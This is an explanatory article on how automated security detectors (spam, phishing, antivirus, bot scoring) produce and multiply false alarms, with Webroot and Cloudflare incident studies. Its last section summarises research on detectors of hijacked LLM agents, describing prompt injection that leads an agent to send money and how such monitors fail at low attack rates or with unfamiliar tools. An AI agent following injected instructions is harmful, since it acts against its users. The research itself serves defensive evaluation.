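# Error scaling in automated security decisions: how a flawed detector takes thousands of wrong actions before anyone notices

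## What automated security decisions are and how they go wrong

An automated security decision is a protective action, such as a block or a quarantine, that a system takes based on a detector's output before anyone has approved it. Much of the software that protects computers, mailboxes and online accounts now makes such decisions. The detector scores an item, such as a file, email, login or website visitor, as malicious or harmless. Some detectors look for malware (software written to do harm). Others look for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), bots, fraud or misuse of accounts.

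Leaving the person out makes the response faster, which matters because an intruder can move from one computer to the next while an analyst is still reading the alert. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, asks organisations to consider letting their tools quarantine malware or isolate an infected computer automatically. It also recommends that staff still be able to choose these actions manually. When a tool acts automatically, a wrong decision takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

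### One email, from arrival to quarantine

Suppose a company whose mail Microsoft hosts receives an email that claims to come from the recipient's bank and asks the recipient to follow a link and confirm a password. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* gives the order of the checks. The service first looks up the sender's reputation and rejects most spam at this step. It then scans the remaining mail for malware, applies any mail rules the company has written, and runs a content filter that looks for spam and phishing.

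In Defender for Office 365, the company's fuller protection package, Microsoft blocks any message that contains a known malicious web address and runs machine-learning models over the structure and word frequencies of the text. If the message or the link still looks suspicious, the service opens the link in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a harmful page can do no damage. Microsoft describes the final verdict as a combination of many checks, including sender authentication, which tests whether the sending server was allowed to use the bank's domain name.

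Each measurable property used in such a verdict is a feature. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes a research phishing detector whose first stage applies rules to five families of features: sender authentication, the relation between the sender's domain and the link's, the form of the web address, urgent language, and requests for credentials. Each rule that fires adds one, two or three points. An email that scores below 2 is classed as benign, one that scores 5 or more is classed as phishing, and scores in between send the email to review. Suppose the fake bank email triggers a three-point rule for a lookalike domain and two one-point rules, one for urgency and one for requesting a password. It scores 5 and is classed as phishing. Without the urgent wording, the same email would score 4 and go to review.

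The threshold is the score at which the system acts. A system can have several, each with its own consequence. Microsoft labels a message with a spam score of 5 or 6 as spam and one with 7, 8 or 9 as high-confidence spam, and by default moves both to the junk folder. Phishing goes to quarantine by default, and high-confidence phishing always does. If the fake bank email lands in that top category, the recipient cannot release it and can only ask an administrator to. It stays in quarantine for 1 to 30 days, depending on the company's setting, and then the service permanently deletes it. All of this can happen without anyone seeing the message, so a real bank email misclassified as high-confidence phishing could be lost the same way.

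### The common actions and how far staff can undo them

- Quarantining a file or message takes the item out of reach but keeps it. On computers that run Defender, staff can restore a file from a central console, on one machine or on many at once. Microsoft warns that some quarantined files may not be recoverable, for instance when the system no longer holds the network credentials to reach them, and Microsoft adds that the computer may have to restart before a restore.
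- Blocking a sender, a website or a visitor is easy to stop doing, usually with one change to a list. Lifting the block does nothing for what it has already turned away: a rejected email sits in no quarantine, and the sender has to send it again. Silent deletion, which some mail filters offer as a setting, is worse still.
- Isolating a computer cuts off most of its network traffic. In the version that Microsoft offers, the machine stays connected to the security services that staff need for their investigation, the isolation has a time limit, and staff can end it whenever they like.
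- Disabling an account locks its owner out. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* has staff switch the account back on from the same console that lists the action.
- Flagging a person, say as a suspected fraudster, changes one entry in a database, and deleting the entry is trivial. Its effects may not be. Someone may already have refused a payment or closed an account on the strength of the flag, and copies of it may sit in other organisations' records.

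Microsoft's claim that staff can undo all the automatic actions in its attack-disruption feature is therefore true in a narrow sense. Undoing an action restores the state of the system, but a hospital ward whose computers were offline for an hour would still have gone without them for that time.

### Rules, signatures and learned models

Detectors come in three kinds, and most products mix them. One kind is the hand-written rule. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, relies mainly on such rules. Its manual, Ubuntu's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, gives the example of a rule that fires when the sender's address mixes digits with letters. Each rule that fires adds or subtracts points, and by default a message that reaches 5 points is marked as spam. The manual calls that threshold quite aggressive and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. It advises against deleting messages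 automatically at all, or at the very least those that score below 15.

A signature is a pattern, such as a string of bytes or a file's digital fingerprint, that identifies a known threat. Antivirus companies constantly write new signatures and send them to customers as updates. A learned model relies on internal weights instead of conditions written by a person. Training adjusts these weights on examples that people have labelled harmless or malicious, until the model's scores separate the two groups.

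Rules are easier to repair than models because an engineer can read a rule but usually cannot read a model. Rules are no safer in principle, because every detector tests for features that accompanied malice in the examples its makers had, not for malice itself. A harmless item with the same features is therefore treated as malicious.

*PiMRef* (2025), a paper that compares phishing detectors, shows that relying on surface features can produce false alarms in a learned model and mostly misses in rule-based filters. D-Fence, a learned model, flagged 2,043 of 2,103 harmless emails, or 97%, in a test collection from a different source than its training mail. Its scores depended heavily on the number of "Received" headers, which mail servers add as they pass a message along, and passing through several servers counted as a sign of harmless mail. Two rule-based filters, SpamAssassin and RSpamd,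 flagged only about 1% and 4% of the same harmless mail. But the rules that fired most often also relied on formatting and delivery quirks, and the filters caught just 2% and 51% of the phishing in the main test set. The paper was written to promote a rival detector and ran the rule filters on default settings, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

Microsoft has had public failures of all three kinds, and they looked much alike from the outside. A signature update in April 2026 led Defender to flag legitimate security certificates as malware, as Underhill reported in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (2026). A learned model marked genuine Adobe emails as spam for two days in April 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. A changed rule marked customers' own outgoing mail as spam,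 according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk*.

### Counting the errors

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item that the system treats as a threat. A false negative, or miss, is a real threat that the system treats as harmless. A detector can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, as Young points out in *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture. Keeping both kinds of error low is difficult, and it takes more than one number to describe how well a detector does it.

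The table below shows how a detector would classify 100,000 emails if 1% of them were phishing. The error rates come from *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), whose detector caught 74.7% of the subtlest phishing emails in its tests and flagged 1.3% of harmless mail.

| | Flagged | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 747 | 253 (misses) | 1,000 |
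| Harmless | 1,287 (false alarms) | 97,713 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,034 | 97,966 | 100,000 |

Four measures come out of it, and each divides by a different total:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 1,287 of 99,000, or 1.3%.
- The detection rate is the share of real threats that the detector flags: 747 of 1,000, or 74.7%. Research papers often call it recall.
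- The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats: 747 of 2,034, or about 37%.

So even with a false-positive rate that sounds small, nearly two out of three quarantined messages are legitimate. Precision also falls as threats get rarer, even if the detector stays the same, which is why Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. The share of all verdicts that are correct is the least useful of these numbers, because this detector gets 98.5% of the emails right and one that flagged nothing would get 99%.

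Vendors' figures need the same care. Microsoft's published targets for its mail service are a false-positive ratio below 1 in 250,000 and more than 99% of spam caught. These can't be compared directly with the figures in the table, because they cover spam in general, most of which the service rejects on the sender's reputation alone, while the 74.7% comes from phishing designed to look ordinary. For automatic containment, such as isolating a computer, Microsoft reports a precision of 99% or higher on its own production data. Taken at face value, that means at most one action in a hundred is wrong, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system misses or how many wrong actions it takes across all customers.

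These measures describe a detector's performance at one time, averaged over everyone. Drift is a change over time in the items a detector checks, or in what marks a threat, that makes its past accuracy a poor guide to its current accuracy. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). Bias means that errors affect one group of people, programs or senders more often than others. For example, an optional setting in Microsoft's spam filter treats every message in a chosen language as spam. If a company turned it on, the resulting false alarms would affect people who write in that language.

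### Three causes of wrong actions

A detector can cause wrong actions because it was never accurate enough for its environment, because an update broke it, or because conditions changed after it was deployed. The person affected cannot tell which of these happened, but the system's operators need to find out because each problem requires a different fix.

A detector can pass its tests and still be inadequate from its first day in service. Operators commonly choose a false-positive budget, say 1%, and set the threshold above the scores of 99% of a sample of harmless mail. This works if the sample resembles the mail the detector will process, but privacy rules often keep organisations from collecting their own mail, so they use public collections. Hakim and colleagues set trained phishing detectors to a 1% budget on older public mail, ran them on a recent collection, and got false-positive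 rates of 20.2% to 22.9%. They calculate that a hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day, where the budget allowed 100. Even a threshold set above the score of every harmless email in the older mail gave a false-positive rate of 8.9%.

The detectors in that experiment could still separate phishing from harmless mail well when the researchers chose the thresholds using the new mail. The problem was that the old thresholds were in the wrong place. The researchers' own detector, designed to address this problem, reached 5.4%, which was better than the others but still more than five times the budget. The hospital example is a projection from a research collection, not a count of actual false alarms, but the same problem can occur wherever harmless mail differs from the sample used to set the thresholds.

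In an update failure, a detector that had been working starts taking wrong actions within hours on every machine that installs a new version. York University (2025) described such a case to its staff and students in November 2025. False detections spread across campus computers in about a day, and the university traced them to a recent version of Defender's detection data. These failures are comparatively easy to diagnose because they begin with a specific version. They are also the only kind that rollback, a return to the last version known to work, really fixes.

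A detector can become less accurate without being altered, because the items it judges change. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes the usual course: defenders update, attackers modify their programs to get past the update, and a model trained at a fixed date slowly loses accuracy because new malware no longer resembles what it learned from. The standard remedy is to have experts label fresh samples and retrain the model, which is slow and expensive. Harmless items change as well. A link-shortening service that only scammers used last year may carry a retailer's newsletters this year, and then the same feature points to a different answer. Gama and colleagues define concept drift as this shift in the relation between the data and the right answer, and *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) adopts their definition. Rolling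 back to an older version of the detector doesn't help, because that version is further out of date.

The causes can also overlap. Microsoft keeps training its spam filter on reports from users and administrators, as any large mail service must to keep up with attackers. Each round of retraining is meant to correct for drift, but it is also an update that can break something.

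## Why one mistake is repeated thousands of times

The harm a broken detector does depends largely on how many items it judges before somebody stops it. A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

wrong actions = harmless items judged per hour × false-positive rate × hours until stopped

Suppose an antivirus service checks 50 million harmless files an hour and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of them, a very low error rate by the standards of research detectors. It would wrongly quarantine 500 files an hour, or 3,000 in total if staff took six hours to notice and stop it. At the same volume, a detector that flagged 1.3% of harmless items, like the phishing detector in the earlier example, would take 650,000 wrong actions in the first hour.

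A human reviewer limits how many wrong actions a flawed detector can cause. An analyst who clears 60 alerts an hour can approve at most 60 wrong quarantines an hour, and the remaining false alarms wait in a queue, where they do no damage. An automatic system acts on those alerts too, without waiting for review.

The formula gives an average, though, and a real incident can land very far from it.

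### Correlated error

The figure of 3,000 comes from 300 million judgments over six hours. If those judgments were of 300 million different files, and the detector's mistakes were independent of each other, the total would fall within about 110 of 3,000 95% of the time.

Now suppose there were only 150 different files, each present on 2 million computers. The detector gives every copy of a file the same verdict, so if it is wrong about one copy, it is wrong about all of them. At the same error rate, the chance that it gets any of the 150 files wrong is 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. When that happens, it wrongly flags the file on all 2 million computers. The average is still 3,000 wrong verdicts, but any actual incident produces at least 2 million.

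This is correlated error: one mistake repeated in many places because they share a detector, an update or a source of verdicts. Its reach depends on how fast the machines pick it up. Say an update contains a single wrong verdict, on a system file that all 2 million machines have, and 20% of the machines install the update each hour. If the vendor withdraws it after 13 minutes, the number of machines that have already quarantined the file is

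2,000,000 × 0.20 × 13/60 ≈ 87,000

This assumes that installations are spread evenly over the hour and that each machine checks the file as soon as the update arrives. After a full hour the count would be 400,000.

A test before release could easily hide how bad this is, because it doesn't measure how many machines hold each file. If the vendor tried the update on a million different clean files and it flagged only this one, the measured false-positive rate would be 1 in a million, a tenth of the rate that produced 3,000 wrong quarantines. The testing lab AV-Comparatives penalises antivirus products even for false alarms on obscure files because, according to its *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017), the rule behind the false alarm is probably still in the product and could flag an important file next time.

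### Identical detectors and fast updates

The machines in the example fail together because they run the same detector over the same copy of Windows. Trend Micro (2025), another antivirus vendor, had a failure of this type in October 2025, when its behaviour monitoring blocked two legitimate programs related to Windows Update. The company listed six detection rules that had misfired, traced them all to one pattern file, and replaced it. Any customer whose computer ran those Windows programs with that file could get the same block.

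Vendors push updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and delays mean more missed attacks. A flawed update spreads just as quickly as a good one. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the web-infrastructure company published after two large outages, a new security rule reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare released its software in stages but sent configuration changes, including updates to its bot detector, to the whole network at once.

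The faster an update spreads, the less it helps to withdraw it quickly. In the example with 2 million machines, withdrawing the update after 13 minutes spares about 96% of them. If the update had reached 90% of the machines in seconds, 1.8 million would have had the wrong verdict before anyone could read the first complaint.

### Verdicts that pass between vendors

Running products from several vendors protects against one vendor's mistake less than it seems to, because vendors share technology and follow each other's verdicts.

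Much of the evidence comes from VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines and shows each one's verdict. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) took 14,423 Windows files that users had just submitted for the first time and had 65 engines rescan them daily for more than a year. They then compared the engines' verdict histories and found that sixteen engines fell into five tight groups. In the largest group, which contained BitDefender and five others, a typical pair of engines had nearly identical histories on 98% of the files, including the days on which their verdicts changed.

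Some of this similarity comes from shared engines and mergers. ZoneAlarm ran Kaspersky's engine, and Avast and AVG had merged. *MalDICT* (2023), a malware data set, counts 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. A mistake in a licensed engine can therefore appear in several brands' products. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2017* (2017), eScan and Adaware, which Zhu and colleagues placed in BitDefender's group, both flagged the same clean package, FurnPlan.

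Copying is harder to prove. Zhu and colleagues used timing, counting it as influence when an engine changed its verdict on a file within seven days after another engine had made the same change. A few engines, including AegisLab and F-Secure, followed many others, but no single engine led all the rest. A verdict that another engine had already held for a week had less influence than a recent change, and "malicious" verdicts of this kind had more influence than "harmless" ones. If the same is true of false alarms, a vendor that has correctly called a file harmless all along does little to get the others to correct their mistake. The method can overstate copying, though, because two companies that react separately to the same news may also change their verdicts in the same week.

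*A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), a study of web addresses, offers a clue to whether scanners share a source. Scanners may independently flag the same addresses as malicious, but if they also consistently give them the same label, such as phishing or malware, they are more likely to share a source.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, doubt that copying and licensing explain as much of the agreement between antivirus engines as the industry believes. They used 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to measure how often each pair of 93 engines agreed, then tried to reproduce those rates from direct links between engines. Sixteen groups of linked engines accounted for about 61% of the agreement. The rest needed a more complicated explanation, which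 they did not find. In a month-by-month analysis, the share explained by direct links grew slowly over the decade, perhaps because vendors were sharing more threat data. Their measure also counts agreement on correct verdicts, which two good engines will often reach without any contact, so the 61% is not an estimate of how many false alarms vendors pass on.

Vendors working independently can also make the same mistake because their engines rely on the same feature. Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of two harmless programs with commercial obfuscation tools, which legitimate companies use to prevent copying, and produced 80 new harmless files. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on harmless programs that hadn't been scrambled, so many were apparently treating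 scrambled code as a sign of malware. Checking these files with a second engine would have done little to catch the error, even if it came from an independent vendor.

Many wrong verdicts do not spread from one engine to others. *DomainHarvester* (2024), which presents a method for finding trustworthy but rarely visited domain names, checked VirusTotal's verdicts on domains and found that three engines caused most of the false alarms. When one engine's vote was enough to call a domain malicious, over 80% of the false alarms were domains that only those three had flagged. The result counts against the idea that any false alarm will spread through the industry, though file scanners may differ from scanners of web addresses.

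Requiring several vendors to agree may not protect a company from a single vendor's error. If the company blocks any file that five vendors call malicious, an error shared across BitDefender's group of six could be enough to block a harmless file. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, addresses this by counting matching labels from related products as one vote. Joyce and colleagues propose also letting each engine's weight change over time, since they found that the relationships between engines can shift within months.

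A file flagged on VirusTotal is not necessarily quarantined on users' computers, either. Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop versions of 36 products and found them generally more cautious than the versions on VirusTotal. But when a product does act on an outside supplier's verdict, even a quick correction can come too late. In *TDR identifying Webroot as threat/score of 8*, a thread on the forum of the security firm WatchGuard, a company representative said that WatchGuard's supplier had classified the main program of Webroot's antivirus as malicious. The supplier soon reversed itself, but by then WatchGuard's product had quarantined the program or shut it down.

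### Actions that set off further actions

The basic formula assumes that wrong actions don't cause further wrong actions. If each wrong action causes m more on average, the total is the original number multiplied by (1 + m + m² + …), which equals the original number divided by (1 − m) when m is below 1. At m = 0.5, the 3,000 wrong quarantines lead to a total of 6,000 wrong actions. If m is 1 or more, wrong actions continue until someone stops them or there is nothing left to act on.

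Security products contain links that could work this way. In Defender, an automated investigation of one alert can trigger another alert, which Microsoft then groups into the same incident. This helps when the original alert is real, because an intruder rarely leaves only one trace. After a false alarm, the second alert may look like further evidence for the mistake. There is also a slower loop if the vendor trains the detector on its own verdicts. The value of m in a live system is hard to know, but the failures at Webroot and Cloudflare both had further effects that lasted longer or grew larger than the original error.

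### Webroot, 24 April 2017

Webroot's antivirus uses small programs on customers' computers, called agents, and a shared store of verdicts in the cloud. On 24 April 2017, a new rule that matched legitimate files went live. SecurityWeek's *Webroot Tags Windows Files, Facebook as Malicious* reported that these files included Windows files signed by Microsoft. Webroot labelled them W32.Trojan.Gen, a generic name for a trojan (malware that poses as ordinary software), and the agents quarantined them, so Windows and other programs could no longer use them. The product also blocked Facebook as a phishing site.

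Webroot (2017) called the cause a "rule error". Pascucci, in *How did Webroot's antivirus signature update create false positives?*, thought the rule was probably heuristic, meaning it looked for suspicious traits rather than an exact match with known malware. A learned model does not seem to have been at fault.

Webroot's safeguards caught the rule after 13 minutes. The company's notice and *A letter from Webroot*, a later apology to customers by Malloy, an executive, both give that length, but the notice puts the start at 11:52 a.m. Mountain Time and the letter puts it at 12:52 p.m. A scanner can check many files in 13 minutes. In *W32.Trojan.Gen false positives*, kentko (2017) posted a log from that day in which the product scanned 17,929 files in 66 seconds and flagged seven.

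After Webroot withdrew the rule, its false positives remained in the company's central threat-intelligence platform. In *W32.Trojan.Gen. False Positive Fix* (2017), the forum thread where Webroot posted its first instructions, staff explained that the company had to reverse them there before the agents could pick up the corrected verdicts. Customers on the forum were still reporting trouble in the following days. One said that files went back into quarantine whenever a computer restarted. Another had switched off every agent and switched them on again the next day after reading that the problem was over, but the product tried to quarantine the same files on the same server. Reinstalling the agent fixed the problem.

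Webroot's first instructions made repair a slow, manual job, with customers restoring files through its online console and overriding the verdict on each one. This was tolerable for a household but nearly useless for managed service providers, which look after the computers of many smaller businesses. iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware* reported that one provider asked how it was supposed to do this for more than 3,000 client sites. Some who tried found that their restore commands never reached the computers. One provider said that a large client had been unable to run transactions for about seven hours. Another customer's laptop would not start and had 200 to 300 items in quarantine. Nearly all were registry entries (Windows settings), which support staff said the available fixes did not cover.

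On Wednesday 26 April, Webroot released an automated repair tool to business customers who opened a support ticket. On Friday the company still had about 80 tickets to work through. The rule had run for 13 minutes, and customers waited roughly 200 times as long for the tool.

At least two customers turned off Webroot's protection to stop the quarantines, which left their machines open to real malware. Malloy wrote that Webroot's protection against threats "was not affected in any way", which may be true of the detector but wasn't true for these customers. Webroot's notices don't include a total for the machines hit, but SecurityWeek reported that some customers had hundreds or even thousands of affected machines.

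### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. A machine learning model calculates most of the scores, and it needs a feature file that lists the traits to use. A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the database's permissions so that accounts could see the details of some underlying tables that had been hidden from them. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates from more than one place. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the traffic-handling software's limit of 200.

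The timeline comes from the account that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Staff start investigating, initially at Workers KV, a storage service |
| 13:05 | Staff route Workers KV and the login service Access around the failing software |
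| 13:37 | Work concentrates on restoring an older feature file |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and distribution of new files and test the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is live worldwide and most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring service, reports failures from about 11:30, which fits the later time better. The eight-minute difference matters little, but there is a larger discrepancy in the outage's length. Cloudflare later put it at about two hours and ten minutes, while 11:28 to 14:30 is three hours. Using the shorter figure would make an estimate of that day's wrong actions more than a quarter lower.

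Staff at first reasonably suspected an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the query that ran every five minutes produced a good or bad file depending on whether it ran on a part that had changed. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks that tried to overwhelm its network with traffic. Its status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that someone was targeting both. The failure became steady once every part of the database produced bad files, but staff did not focus mainly on the feature file until two hours after they had started looking.

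The same oversized file caused different damage depending on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests along, a customer was using. It crashed the newer version, so visitors got an error page whether they were people or bots. This was a serious outage, but it produced no wrong verdicts because the system had not classified any visitors.

The older version kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's scale runs from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Zero is outside the scale, and Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines it as "not computed". But a blocking rule may not make an exception for zero. The example in Cloudflare's *Custom rules* blocks requests to a login page if the score is below 30. A rule like this treated a missing score as a sign of a bot and blocked real visitors.

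The effect on each customer probably depended on how they had written their rule. Cloudflare's *Get started with Bot Management for Enterprise* suggests beginning with a rule for scores of exactly 1, which a score of zero would not trigger, and recommends that most customers later block or challenge everything below 30. Customers who had taken both steps would therefore have been worse off that day than those who had taken only the first.

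For this type of rule, the false-positive rate in the formula rises to 100%. A login page with 10,000 genuine visits an hour would refuse about 30,000 visits in three hours, or somewhat fewer because some good files got through early on. Cloudflare said only that customers with bot-blocking rules would have seen large numbers of false positives.

Wrong blocks are also harder to notice than crashes. A crash returns a server error, which monitoring tools count. In Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test caught the errors within three minutes. A person mistakenly blocked as a bot gets the same response as a real bot, so the protection appears to be working unusually well. Cloudflare's chart of the outage shows server errors, so it leaves out the wrong blocks.

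The failure also spread to other Cloudflare products. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human, stopped loading. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the controls for switching off a misfiring rule. The email security product temporarily lost a source of sender reputation data and became less accurate at detecting spam. After Cloudflare restored the old feature file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for most of an hour.

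In a 2026 follow-up, also titled *Code Orange*, Cloudflare reported that its systems would now reject a feature file they could not read and keep using the previous one, or let traffic through if there was no previous one. That should prevent the crash, but a file that loads normally and produces bad scores would still pass this check, and staff would have to discover the mistake from its effects on visitors.

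## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed threats

During Cloudflare's outage, customers who blocked only requests with a bot score of 1 probably fared better than those who blocked every request scoring below 30. On an ordinary day, though, the narrower rule lets more bots through. With any detector that produces a score, a threshold that lets through more harmless items also lets through more threats.

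### The ROC curve

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed threats, and vice versa, because harmless items and threats get overlapping scores. Suppose a phishing detector gives harmless emails an average score of 0 and phishing emails an average of 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 emails if 1% of them were phishing.

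| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15,707 | 159 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2,252 | 500 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 134 | 841 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 3 | 977 | 88% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 removes 99% of the false alarms but multiplies the misses by more than five. An operator can choose any row, but no row has both the few misses of the top one and the few false alarms of the bottom one. Getting both requires a better detector, whose features push the two groups of scores further apart.

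A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots these pairs of rates for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Axelsson points out that every detector's curve runs between the same two corners, because both rates are 0 when the detector flags nothing and 1 when it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between them. If a detector's curve fell below the diagonal, its operator would get better results by reversing every verdict.

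Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The area covers all false-positive rates, but a company that can tolerate false alarms on one email in a thousand will use only the far left of the curve. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a false-positive rate of 0.13% it catches only about one phishing email in six.

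Neither rate depends on how common threats are, so the curve doesn't show how precision falls as they get rarer.

### What an alarm means when threats are rare

Bayes' theorem gives the precision that follows from a base rate. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N items, N × b are threats, and the detector flags N × b × d of them. It also flags N × (1 − b) × f harmless items. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels out:

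precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson worked this through for a small network of a few dozen computers whose logs contain a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intruders. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the others raises about 10 false alarms, for a precision of 66% (misprinted as 0.66% in the 1999 paper). At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, it raises 14 correct alarms and the same 10 false ones, and precision is 58%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a journal version from 2000, corrects the misprint and adds evidence from factories and power stations that operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

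Losing 30% of the detections lowered precision by only eight percentage points. False alarms lower it far more. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would reduce precision to 17%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to 2%. To reach 99% precision, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 5 million harmless records.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. The result also depends on what counts as one item. A detector that judges whole login sessions instead of single log records has fewer items to judge and a higher base rate of intrusions, so with the same error rates, a larger share of its alarms are real. Still, he expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions.

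The same arithmetic makes misses look negligible. At a 70% detection rate, more than 99.999% of the records that raise no alarm are harmless, because nearly all records are harmless. But if the detector judges each intrusion once, it misses 0.6 intrusions a day, or about 220 a year.

A threshold can also look much stricter than it is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that monitors 1,000 traits, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one trait. The chance of matching on 15 particular traits chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But there are so many ways to pick 15 traits from 1,000 that the system would flag about 226 of every million innocent people. If a population of a million innocent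 people also contained ten real targets and the system found them all, only about 4% of the people it flagged would be real targets. The calculation assumes that a person's traits are independent, which they rarely are, but a fraud detector that adds up many weak signs can run into the same problem.

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Researchers often test detectors on data with far more attacks than any operator would meet. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how much this matters for a fairly new threat, the hijacking of agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks with tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them, for example by sending money. The detectors look for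 signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls.

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source. They then trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and calculated how precise the alerts would be if only 1% to 10% of sessions were attacks.

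One of these detectors was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used features such as the agent's choice of tools and the length of the session. Its AUROC was 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77.1% of those in the test data and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alerts would be right. At a 2% attack rate, its precision (the share of alerts that are right) was 0.076, or 12 false alerts for every correct one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.004. A small neural network that read the tool calls in order had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and a higher precision at a 2% attack rate, 0.238, but it caught only 68.2% of attacks.

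The mix of harmless sessions also had a large effect on precision. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were hard. The precision of 0.076 comes from a test pool in which 27% of harmless sessions were hard. Precision could differ as much as threefold between two companies with the same detector, threshold and attack rate, because one uses its agents for work that looks more like an attack.

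The detectors also failed on unfamiliar tools. The researchers hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, to imitate a company whose agents use tools missing from the training data. Once about half the tool calls were unfamiliar, a simpler model that ignored tool names did as well as the logistic regression. With every name hidden, the simpler model also beat the neural network, whose AUROC had fallen to 0.674. The thresholds failed even more badly, with the false-positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression.

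Much of this happened because the training data contained no unknown tools, so the models had never learned how to treat one, and their default values pushed sessions towards "attack". Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the neural network's false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. But thresholds can also fail for other reasons. Another detector converted the full text of each step into numbers, so unknown tool names caused it no special problem. Yet on three types of work it hadn't trained on, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%. On the other two tested, banking and email, it caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of attacks.

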